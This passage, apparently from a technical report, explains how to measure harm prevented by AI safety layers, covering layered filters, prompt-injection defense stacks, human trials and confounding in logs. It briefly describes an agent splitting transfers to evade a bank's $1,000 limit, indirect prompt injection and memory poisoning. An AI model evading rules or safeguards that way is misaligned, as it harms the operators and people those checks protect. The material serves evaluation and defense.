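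A good test result doesn't show that a safeguard is running everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The classifiers prevented nothing in those exchanges, however well they do in a test.

Small technical differences can matter too. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Because of this, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A test that recorded only the classifier's decisions would have missed the error.

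Users see an answer as the model writes it, so some harmful text can appear before the filter stops it. Sharma and colleagues judged complete answers in their main test, but they checked this separately on about 10,000 attempts. In 1.17 percent of them, the text a user would have seen before the block was already harmful. If the main test didn't already count these cases, the guarded success rate rises from 4.4 to about 5.6 percent, and the preventable fraction falls from 94.9 to 93.5 percent.

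An evaluator can catch most of these problems by running the guarded arm through the same app or interface that users have, grading exactly what appears on the screen, and logging the filter's decision for every prompt. The evaluator can also include a few prompts that the filter should always block. If one gets through, the filter is probably off.

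## Dividing the credit between several safety layers

Anthropic's input and output classifiers together lowered the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but that result doesn't show how much each classifier contributed. An operator needs to know this if one layer is expensive or blocks too many harmless questions. Testing each layer alone and adding up the results usually gives the wrong total.

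### Four combinations of two filters

Suppose the health assistant's filter consists of an input filter and an output filter. The operator tests all four combinations, with each filter on or off, and keeps the model's refusal training in place throughout. The table shows invented numbers of harmful outcomes per 100,000 conversations.

| | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter off | 100 | 50 |
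| Input filter on | 60 | 35 |

The input filter alone prevents 40 harms, and the output filter alone prevents 50. These add up to 90, but the two filters together prevent only 65. Removing one filter at a time from the full system gives a total that is too low. The number of harms rises by 15 without the input filter and by 25 without the output filter, which adds up to only 40.

The totals differ because some harms would be stopped by either filter. Suppose each filter stops the same cases whether or not the other is on, and neither causes harm. Then, of the 100 harms that occur with no filter, 15 would be stopped only by the input filter, 25 only by the output filter, 25 by either one, and 35 by neither. Testing each filter alone counts the 25 shared harms twice, and removing one filter at a time leaves them out.

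Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causes of disease. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, cites a French study of esophageal cancer. Without adjustment for other factors, 70.9 percent of cases were attributable to drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day and 32.4 percent to smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, although eliminating both habits would prevent 86.2 percent of cases. Separate shares add up to the combined share only if nobody has both exposures or if each exposure adds the same amount of risk whether or not the other is present. The equivalent conditions for filters are that no conversation passes through both or that each filter prevents the same number of harms whether or not the other is on.

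### Sequential and average fractions

In 1995 the statisticians Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed removing risk factors one after another and crediting each with the additional disease it prevents. The result is a sequential attributable fraction:

Sequential fraction of a factor = joint fraction with it − joint fraction of the factors already removed

For the health assistant, the risk factors are the lack of an input filter and the lack of an output filter. The unguarded risk is 100 harms per 100,000 conversations, so each number below is both the number of harms prevented per 100,000 conversations and the percentage of unguarded harm prevented.

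| Order of installation | Input filter | Output filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter first | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Output filter first | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Average of both orders | 27.5 | 37.5 | 65 |

*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) shows from the definition that the total is the same in any order. Eide and Gefeller's average attributable fraction is the mean over all orders, which here is 27.5 percent for one filter and 37.5 percent for the other. It gives each filter half of the 25 shared harms. In the French cancer study, the averages are 62.4 percent for alcohol and 23.9 percent for smoking.

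Epidemiologists usually estimate these fractions with a statistical model, because they can't switch smoking on and off. Ferguson and colleagues warn that many such models ignore the effects of risk factors on each other. A better diet may lower blood pressure, for example, which leaves less for a blood pressure program to achieve. Evaluators of AI safety can measure such effects by testing every combination of layers. If the input filter leads people to disguise their questions, the output filter may catch fewer of them, but only a test that lets users rephrase would show this.

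The average over all orders is also the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Mathematical indices for the influence of risk factors* proves that the Shapley value matches an index that divides the blame for a disease equally among the factors involved. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* treats its Shapley values as a way to allocate responsibility, not as a causal claim. The same caution applies to filters, because switching on the input filter prevents either 40 or 15 harms, and 27.5 is only the average of the two.

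The average also depends on what counts as one layer. Suppose the company adds an exact copy of its input filter, which prevents no further harm. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three filters now gives 33.3 to the output filter and 15.8 to each input filter. Together, the two input filters receive 31.7, more than the 27.5 the single filter received. The company should therefore settle its list of layers before it divides the credit.

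### Which number fits which decision

| Decision | Number to use | Health assistant, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release the product with both filters | Joint effect, with the remaining risk | 65 prevented, 35 remaining |
| Install a first filter | Effect when added first | Input 40, output 50 |
| Remove one of the filters | Effect when added last | Input 15, output 25 |
| Report each filter's share of the credit | Average over all orders | Input 27.5, output 37.5 |

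The effect of adding a layer last shows only what would happen if that layer alone were removed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found no leaks with an output filter alone and none with all defenses combined. With every defense except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks succeeded. Removing the other defenses therefore made no measurable difference, and removing the output filter raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, but an operator who removed both would have no protection left.

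Sometimes an earlier layer leaves a later one with nothing to do. *MutMem* (2026) tested a series of defenses against poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory. One defense kept the agent from selecting any of the poisoned entries, so the last defense never had to act and its effect remains unknown.

"Removing" a layer can also mean several things. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied their own security gateway, which sends doubtful inputs to a classifier. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what "off" meant. When they left it running but replaced its answers with a constant, they found that its answers could change at most 152 decisions. Even a much stronger classifier barely changed the results, because the gateway blocked most doubtful inputs regardless of the classifier's answer. An evaluator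 who removes a layer should therefore report whether the system then blocks or allows the cases the layer would have judged.

### Multiplying miss rates

Developers who haven't tested their layers together often estimate the joint effect by multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. The health assistant's input filter misses 60 percent of harms and its output filter misses 50 percent, so multiplication predicts that 30 of the 100 harms remain. The test found 35, so the filters miss the same cases more often than they would if they failed independently.

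*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact relationship for two layers that check the same inputs, where m₁ and m₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

Joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For the health assistant, ρ is about 0.2. Assuming independence causes only a modest error here because both filters are weak, but the assumption is riskier for good filters. If each filter missed only 5 percent, multiplying the miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 0.25 percent, but the same correlation would make it 1.2 percent, nearly five times as high.

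Two filters can miss the same cases without sharing a design flaw, because some cases are harder for any filter to catch. Suppose 50 of the 100 unguarded harms come from plainly worded questions and 50 from disguised ones. The input filter misses 40 percent of the plain cases and 80 percent of the disguised ones, and the output filter misses 25 percent and 75 percent. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, 5 plain cases and 30 disguised cases get past both, which gives the 35 in the test. On a benchmark with only plain questions, multiplying the two filters' miss rates would appear to be correct.

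Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Whether the miss rates of AI safeguards can be multiplied together seems to depend on how different the safeguards are. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4 percent of the actions, and each of two language models acting as judges missed 10.5 percent.

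| Combination | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one judge | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Two judges | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |

The patterns caught 52 of the 59 actions that one judge missed, while a second judge caught only 30. Both judges were Anthropic models, but using a judge from another company did not help much.

A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught no harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed. The results also depended on how Yang counted actions that a judge passed to a human reviewer. One judge missed 1.4 percent of harmful actions if those passed to a reviewer counted as caught, and 9.8 percent if they didn't.

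These results don't show that patterns and judges fail independently in general. Yang had too little data to rule out a moderate correlation, and nobody in the test was trying to evade both. The patterns missed 52.9 percent of the actions in a set they weren't written for, so they were of little use there even if their misses were unrelated to the judges'.

### A test of 66 combinations

Few published evaluations test every combination of their layers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defenses and found only one evaluation that did. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger example. It studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or file. It tested five stacks of four defenses each, along with every smaller combination within each stack. Including the undefended agent, this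 made 66 versions, each of which attempted 40 ordinary tasks and faced 240 attacks.

One of the stacks can be split into two pairs, which gives a real two-by-two comparison.

| Defenses | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) and PromptArmor (neutralizes suspicious text) | 2.9 percent | 57.5 percent |
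| TaskShield (checks the agent's actions) and CommandSans (removes command-like text) | 0.0 percent | 50.0 percent |
| All four | 0.0 percent | 5.0 percent |

Averaged over both orders of adding the two pairs, Spotlighting and PromptArmor together lower the attack success rate by 5.2 percentage points, and TaskShield and CommandSans together lower it by 8.1. But adding Spotlighting and PromptArmor to the other pair prevented no further attacks in this test and lowered the share of completed tasks from 50 to 5 percent.

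The benefits of the two pairs overlap, but together they interfere with tasks more than their separate effects would predict. Separately, the pairs reduce task completion by 22.5 and 30 percentage points, and together they reduce it by 75. If their effects on tasks had been independent, the agent would have completed about 36 percent of tasks. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between defenses. In some cases, one defense had removed or reworded information that another needed to approve a legitimate action. Fixing how the defenses pass information to each other raised task completion to 35 percent without letting any attack through.

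A different pair of defenses marked the boundaries of outside content and limited the agent's tools. With this pair, 0.4 percent of attacks (one in 240) succeeded, and the agent completed 77.5 percent of tasks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each stack, 8 percent succeeded against this pair and 8 percent against the four-defense stack, so the larger stack had no measurable advantage against attackers who knew the defenses.

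### How many combinations to run

If each of k layers can be on or off, there are 2ᵏ combinations. Testing every combination takes 4 versions of the system for two layers, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. At 400 questions per version, ten layers would require 409,600 answers. There are even more combinations if the order of the layers matters. Chen and colleagues calculate that 13 defenses can form 19,045 ordered stacks of one to four.

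Many decisions require testing only some of these combinations. Measuring the layers' joint effect takes two versions of the system, one with all the layers and one with none. Measuring the effect of removing each layer on its own takes the full system plus one version for each missing layer, or 11 versions for ten layers. Only averaging a layer's effect over every order in which the layers could be added requires all the combinations.

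Checking stored text for what a filter would have blocked also works for several layers. Yang had the patterns and four judges rate the same actions, and could then calculate the result of every combination. This method fails when one layer changes another's input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested six safeguards one at a time and predicted from the results that attackers would succeed on 47 percent of harmful requests. They succeeded on 57 percent against the assembled system. A version with seven safeguards refused 83 percent of a set of harmless prompts instead of the predicted 60 percent, including 23 of 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself.

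For average fractions with many risk factors, Ferguson and colleagues suggest sampling at least 1,000 random orders. This saves a lot of calculation but may not save much testing. Ten layers have about 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 combinations to test, and 1,000 random orders would include nearly all of those combinations.

The evaluator can test fewer versions by covering only the system with no layers, with each layer alone and with each pair of layers, which takes 56 versions for ten layers. The evaluator can then estimate the risk for larger combinations, assuming that three or more layers don't interact in ways that are missing from the pairs. Risk ratios work better for this estimate, because even independent layers can prevent some of the same harms. To check the estimate, the evaluator can test the full system as a 57th version. If the measured risk is far from the estimate,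 the evaluator needs to test more of the larger combinations before dividing the credit.

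## Trials that measure harm to people

An offline test of the health assistant ends when a grader marks an answer as dangerous. The answer hurts someone only if a user believes it, takes the dose and falls ill. Researchers can observe these steps in a trial with human participants, which costs more than an offline test and needs many more conversations.

### From a dangerous answer to an injury

The number of dangerous answers is only a surrogate measure for injuries. The table gives figures for the health assistant's filter at each step from answer to injury. All of them are invented. The injury figures are the ones used so far, and the others are made up to fit them.

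| Per 100,000 conversations | Without the filter | With the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 800 | 30 | 96 percent |
| Wrong doses taken | 500 | 175 | 65 percent |
| People injured | 100 | 35 | 65 percent |

Half of the dangerous answers lead someone to take a wrong dose, causing 400 wrong doses without the filter and 15 with it. Mistakes unrelated to the assistant, such as misreading a measuring spoon, cause another 100 in each arm. The remaining 60 wrong doses with the filter come from people it turns away, who guess the dose or ask somewhere else. One wrong dose in five causes an injury.

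Counting only dangerous answers overstates the filter's benefit because it leaves out people who were harmed without seeing a dangerous answer, including those whose requests the filter blocked.

Wrong doses are a better surrogate in this example. Every injury follows from a wrong dose, and a wrong dose is equally likely to injure someone in either arm, so injuries and wrong doses fall by the same percentage. The percentages would differ if the filter stopped mostly small overdoses and missed the large ones. The remaining wrong doses would then be more dangerous on average, and counting wrong doses would overstate the percentage of injuries the filter prevents.

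For AI agents, the corresponding steps are what the agent writes, attempts and completes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured all three in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. When Meta's Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never recommended breaking the rules. When it had a tool for making transfers and the requests involved some arithmetic, it attempted a prohibited transfer in 82 percent of cases and completed one in 41 percent.

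These figures come from separate runs, so they do not establish that a guardrail stopped half of the violations. Yu and colleagues counted attempts in runs where the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and completed violations in runs where it let them through. Agents could behave differently in the two settings. In one example, an agent asked to move $2,000 tried to send the full amount when the bank blocked prohibited transfers, and made two transfers of $1,000 when it did not.

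The 41 percent is therefore the risk without blocking. To measure how much harm blocking prevents, an evaluator would also need to count the violations agents complete while it is on. That number may not be zero, since a block that checks only the size of each transfer would miss a payment split into smaller transfers.

### A trial with all three arms

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few trials to measure a harm to people under three conditions, which were AI with safeguards, AI without safeguards and no AI. The trial measured lost learning among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details.

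The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three arms for four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students solved practice problems and then took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The three groups differed only in the help they had during the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. The second group could also ask GPT-4 for help through a plain chat window. The third group used GPT-4 with safeguards. These were in a longer prompt, which told the model to give hints instead of full solutions and included the correct answers.

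| Average score, from 0 to 1 | No AI | Plain GPT-4, compared with no AI | GPT-4 with safeguards, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 0.284 | +0.137 (48 percent higher) | +0.361 (127 percent higher) |
| Exam without help | 0.321 | −0.054 (17 percent lower) | −0.004 (1 percent lower) |

Students who had practiced with plain GPT-4 did worse on the exam, which they took on their own, even though their practice scores had made it look like a success. Practice scores would therefore have been a badly misleading surrogate for learning, because a trial that measured only those scores would have found no harm for the safeguards to prevent.

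Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those given the safeguarded version thought they had done better on the exam, although their scores were no higher.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain version as a crutch. Students most often began by asking for the answer, and GPT-4 gave a correct one only about half the time.

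### How much of the loss the safeguards removed

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the exam results to standard deviations so that they can compare them with other trials. The loss is 0.19 standard deviations with plain GPT-4 and 0.01 with the safeguards. The share of the AI-caused loss that the safeguards removed is therefore:

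(0.19 − 0.01)/0.19 = 95 percent

This is the same measure that gave 81 percent for the health assistant, because it counts only the harm the AI added. The original exam scores, which involve less rounding, give a result of 1 − 0.004/0.054, or 93 percent.

Both percentages are much less precise than they look. The standard errors are 0.022 for the loss with plain GPT-4 and 0.013 for the loss with safeguards. Donohue and Christensen (2024), in a report also called *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and updated in 2026, repeated the main analysis on the original data. Their 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 0.098 to a loss of 0.010 for plain GPT-4, and from a loss of 0.031 to a gain of 0.022 for the safeguarded version. If the true loss with plain GPT-4 was near 0.010, the safeguards had very little loss to prevent, and a small error in the estimate for the safeguarded version would change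 the percentage greatly.

To get an interval for the share itself, one can test each possible value. If the safeguards remove a share s of the loss, the loss with safeguards should equal (1 − s) times the loss without them. The difference between the two sides, D, should then be zero apart from chance:

D = 0.004 − (1 − s) × 0.054

Standard error of D = √(0.013² + (1 − s)² × 0.022²)

A value of s is in the 95 percent interval if D is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. For s = 0, which means the safeguards removed none of the loss, D is −0.050 and its standard error is 0.0256, so zero is right at the edge of the interval. The other edge is about 160 percent, which would mean that students with the safeguarded version learned more than students without AI.

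This calculation treats the two estimates as independent, but they share a control group. If the control classes did unusually well by chance, both versions of GPT-4 would look worse than they are. If the control group accounts for half of the variance in the safeguarded estimate, which is plausible for groups of similar size, the interval runs from about 32 to 188 percent. The data would still be compatible with safeguards that removed only a third of the loss.

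The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. The simple comparisons that Bastani and colleagues registered before the trial show losses of 0.035 without the safeguards and 0.006 with them, so the safeguards removed 83 percent of the loss. If the analysis includes the honors classes, which the school did not fill at random, the share is 102 percent.

The evidence that the safeguards helped at all is better. In the preregistered comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, students with safeguards scored 0.028 higher on the exam, with a 95 percent interval from 0.005 to 0.052. This interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual students, and the test does not appear to account for that.

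The safeguarded version may still have done some harm, even though its loss was not statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.013, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of about 0.036 (2.8 standard errors), which is two-thirds of the estimated loss with plain GPT-4. The trial could easily have missed a smaller loss.

### Why two arms would not have been enough

A company that sells a tutor with safeguards might compare it only with no AI. In this trial, it would have found a loss of 0.004 and could have called the product safe. Such a comparison lacks assay sensitivity for the safeguards' effect, because it cannot show whether the tutor would have been just as harmless without them.

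Comparing only plain GPT-4 with no AI would have measured the loss of 0.054 but not the effect of the safeguards. If the trial had compared only the two versions of GPT-4, it would have found the gap of 0.050 but not how much of the harm the safeguards prevented. They could have prevented most of a loss of 0.054 or half of a loss of 0.100, or added a benefit to a tool that did no harm.

An unguarded tool may do no harm. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Bassner and colleagues that had the same three kinds of arm and included 275 programming students in Munich. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ChatGPT gained 0.01 standard deviations less knowledge, and those with a tutor designed to guide students gained 0.07 less. Neither difference is clearly distinct from zero. The formula would give minus 600 percent for these results, which is meaningless because ChatGPT caused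 no clear loss for the tutor to remove.

In Contractor and Reyes' own trial, undergraduates allowed to use AI while studying a new topic scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it. The 95 percent estimate therefore applies to the Turkish students, who were practicing math with GPT-4, and may not hold for other students, subjects or models.

Even with three arms, the trial doesn't show which safeguards worked. The longer prompt gave GPT-4 the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers, which made its help more accurate. It also told GPT-4 to withhold the full solution and to ask students for their own work first. Some of these changes might matter much more than others. They also differ in effort, since teachers have to write out the solution and common mistakes for every problem, while telling the model to withhold solutions takes one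 sentence.

Bastani and colleagues have some indirect evidence that withholding the answers mattered more. Students did worse on practice problems where plain GPT-4 tended to get the reasoning wrong, but there was no clear further effect on the matching exam problems. If wrong answers had been the main cause of the lost learning, the exam results should have suffered too. However, GPT-4 also makes more mistakes on harder problems, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

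Two more arms would answer the question directly. One would give GPT-4 the solutions and let it reveal them, and the other would tell GPT-4 to give only hints but not provide it with the solutions. With the two existing versions, these arms would form a two-by-two comparison like the one for the health assistant's input and output filters.

### Two biology studies with a missing arm

Researchers have also run trials to test whether AI helps people with no laboratory experience do work that could be misused. The two studies below compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet, but neither can show how much harm a safety layer prevents.

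| Study | Internet only | AI with safeguards | AI with safeguards reduced or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Yes | Missing | Yes |
| Written and computer tasks | Yes | Yes | Missing |

The research group Active Site ran the laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet-only arm.

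The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of the effect is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced completion to about a quarter or raised it more than twofold. Participants with AI got further through the procedures, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Either the AI helped with the early steps but not with the hardest ones, or it helped throughout and the trial was too small to show it in the final result.

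To measure what the classifiers prevent, Active Site would have needed a third arm using the same models with the classifiers on. That arm would not have been informative in 2025, because the models did not measurably increase completion even with the classifiers off. It would be more useful with newer models if they help novices more.

One of the trial's organizers, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, imagines a future trial in which AI raises the completion rate by 15 percentage points. The rate would then rise from 6.6 percent with the internet alone to 21.6 percent with unguarded AI. If classifiers removed the whole increase, the trial would need about 80 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting their effect. If they removed half, it would need about 400 per arm.

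The organizer says the original trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and that adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. Adding a version of the same models with a safety layer should be just as easy, but the extra arm would need enough participants of its own.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models had their usual safeguards, yet 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

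This result raises concern about the safeguards, but it does not rule out that they prevented some harm. Without them, accuracy might have been the same or twice as high. Participants might also have met little resistance because the questions came from scientific tests and looked harmless. Adding an arm with the same models and no safeguards would show how much the safeguards reduce accuracy. Researchers would also need different questions to test whether the safeguards stop someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

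The study's design is also weaker than a fully randomized trial. Ten participants, who came from fields outside science and engineering, alternated between AI and internet-only tasks in a fixed order. The other 47 each worked in a single condition, usually on one coding task.

Each study lacks an arm that the other has, but filling the gap with the other study's results would be a serious mistake. AI with safeguards made people about four times as accurate at answering questions in one study, while AI without classifiers did not measurably help people grow cells and assemble DNA by hand in the other. Comparing these results would lead to the absurd conclusion that safeguards make AI more useful for dangerous work. A more likely explanation is that answering questions is much easier to improve with AI than lab work. Both outcomes are still surrogates for the harm a biological weapon would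 cause, because no trial can let participants proceed to the harm itself.

### How many conversations a trial needs

When harm is rare, a trial has to be large for enough of it to occur. The usual formula for the number of conversations per arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [R₀(1 − R₀) + R₁(1 − R₁)] / (R₀ − R₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from the test's power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For the health assistant, R₀ is 0.00100 and R₁ is 0.00035, which gives about 25,000 conversations per arm. The evaluator can expect about 25 injuries without the filter and 9 with it.

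Most trials of AI's effect on people are small. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, only three had more than 1,000 participants, and the median trial had 110. Trials of this size can measure exam scores or success at a task, but not an injury that happens once in a thousand conversations.

Surrogate outcomes are tempting because they occur more often. The requirements per arm, based on the first table in this section, are as follows.

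| Outcome | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | About 1,100 |
| Wrong doses taken | About 5,000 |
| People injured | About 25,000 |

In this example, counting wrong doses makes the trial five times smaller and still gives the right result, 65 percent. Counting dangerous answers makes it more than twenty times smaller, but would give 96 percent.

Researchers could also recruit people at higher risk, such as carers who handle dangerous medicines every day. If their risk were ten times as high in both arms, 2,500 conversations per arm would be enough. The result might not apply to ordinary users, though, because carers may respond differently to a blocked answer.

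A sample of 25,000 conversations per arm is enough to show that the filter works, but not to estimate its effect precisely. With 25 injuries in one arm and 9 in the other, the 95 percent interval for the preventable fraction would run from about 24 to 84 percent. If the filter lowered the risk only from 100 to 80 per 100,000, the trial would need about 353,000 conversations per arm to detect the effect.

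A three-arm trial may need to be even larger, depending on the question. Showing that the guarded assistant is more dangerous than searching without an assistant would take about 192,000 conversations per arm, because the trial must distinguish a risk of 35 per 100,000 from a risk of 20 per 100,000. A trial with 25,000 per arm would probably find no significant difference, and the company could mistake that for evidence that its guarded assistant adds no risk.

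### People who don't follow the plan

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but some participants then ignore the tool they were given or use a different one. The standard solution is to analyze everyone in the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the Turkish trial, five class sessions that should have used GPT-4 went ahead without it, for reasons such as late laptops. Bastani and colleagues still counted those classes in their assigned GPT-4 arms. Excluding the five sessions hardly changed the results.

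The rule matters more when people have a reason to leave their arm. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the health assistant's guarded arm involve people so determined to get an answer that they get around the filter by asking another chatbot. These people account for 25 of the arm's 35 injuries. An analyst who removed them for not really using the filter would be left with 10 injuries in 95,000 conversations. The filter would then seem to prevent 89 percent of harm instead of 65 percent, because the analyst had removed high-risk people from only one arm.

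A researcher may still want to know how a tool affects the people who use it. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, only about two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. Permission raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points on average. Assuming that permission made no difference to students who ignored it, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of 10.4 points among those who used AI because it was allowed. A college deciding whether to allow AI needs the 7.2-point figure, since it can't make every student use AI.

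Dropout creates a similar problem, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as not completing the work. By that count, 68.8 percent of the AI arm and 55.3 percent of the internet arm succeeded in growing cells, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among only those who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The result for all participants is safer to rely on, because access to AI might have affected who stayed.

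Counting missing people as failures makes sense when success means finishing a long laboratory task, but no assumption works as well for injuries. If the health assistant's trial lost track of 2 percent of its participants, 500 of the 25,000 people in each arm would be missing. Counting them all as injured would add 500 injuries to each arm and reduce the filter's apparent benefit to about 3 percent. Counting them all as unharmed would hide anyone who stopped replying because they were in the hospital. If 16 of the missing people in the guarded arm had been injured and none in the other arm had, the filter's apparent benefit would disappear.

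A trial of rare harm needs nearly complete follow-up. Participants could agree in advance to let researchers check their hospital records, which would cover people who stop answering messages. Paying participants more if they return also helps. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and 97 percent came back for the second.

### When the arms affect each other

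Participants can also pass the effects of one arm to another, which is called spillover. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. Donohue and Christensen point out that students in different classes of the Turkish school could have shared strategies or GPT-4's answers.

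The obvious danger with a safety layer is that someone without the filter passes a harmful answer to someone with it. Suppose this happens to one in ten people in the health assistant's guarded arm, and they then face the unguarded risk. The guarded arm's risk would be 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 100, or 41.5 per 100,000, so the filter would appear to prevent 58.5 percent of harm instead of 65 percent. The smaller difference would also be harder to detect, so the trial would need about 32,000 conversations per arm.

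Researchers can reduce spillover by assigning groups of people who talk to each other, such as households or school classes, to the same arm. They should at least assign people rather than single conversations, because otherwise a user whose question the filter blocks could open a new chat, land in the unguarded arm and get the answer there. The trial would attribute any resulting injury to the unguarded arm, even though the filter had failed to protect that person.

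Assigning groups instead of individuals multiplies the required sample size by the design effect, as clusters of similar prompts do in an offline test. If researchers assigned whole clinics with 500 patients each, even a correlation of 0.001 between patients would raise the requirement by half, from 25,000 to about 37,500 per arm. Assigning households of four with a correlation of 0.05 would raise it by only 15 percent. The smallest group that contains most of the sharing is therefore usually the best choice.

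## Estimating prevented harm from live traffic

The health assistant's trial needs about 25,000 conversations per arm. An operator with two million conversations a month gets enough for both arms in less than a day. Skipping the trial and comparing guarded with unguarded conversations in the logs usually gives a misleading result, because whoever decided which conversations to guard rarely chose them at random.

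### Protection goes where people expect harm

Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. People who take a drug may therefore die more often than people who don't, even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the "indication" is the doctor's reason for prescribing.

AI companies also put their safety layers where they expect harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Biology conversations therefore had some of the strictest safeguards and probably also some of the most dangerous requests. Someone who compared them with conversations about cooking might wrongly conclude that safeguards cause harm.

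Suppose the health assistant's operator can't yet filter every conversation, so it starts with those it considers high-risk, such as conversations about opioids or doses for small children. The table shows invented results for one million conversations.

| | With the filter | Harms | Risk per 100,000 | Without the filter | Harms | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | 180,000 | 252 | 140 | 20,000 | 80 | 400 |
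| Low-risk conversations | 80,000 | 7 | 8.75 | 720,000 | 180 | 25 |
| All conversations | 260,000 | 259 | 100 | 740,000 | 260 | 35 |

The filter lowers the risk by 65 percent in both high-risk and low-risk conversations, but in the totals in the bottom row it appears to raise the risk from 35 to 100. This is because 69 percent of the guarded conversations are high-risk, compared with 3 percent of the unguarded ones.

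The operator can correct this by calculating what the risk would be if both arms had the same mix as the whole traffic, 20 percent high-risk and 80 percent low-risk:

With the filter: 0.20 × 140 + 0.80 × 8.75 = 35

Without the filter: 0.20 × 400 + 0.80 × 25 = 100

### What adjustment can't fix

The correction works only if the operator has recorded everything that affects both whether the filter is used and the risk of harm. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes this problem for algorithms that predict crime or loan defaults, where unrecorded factors may influence both the decision and the outcome.

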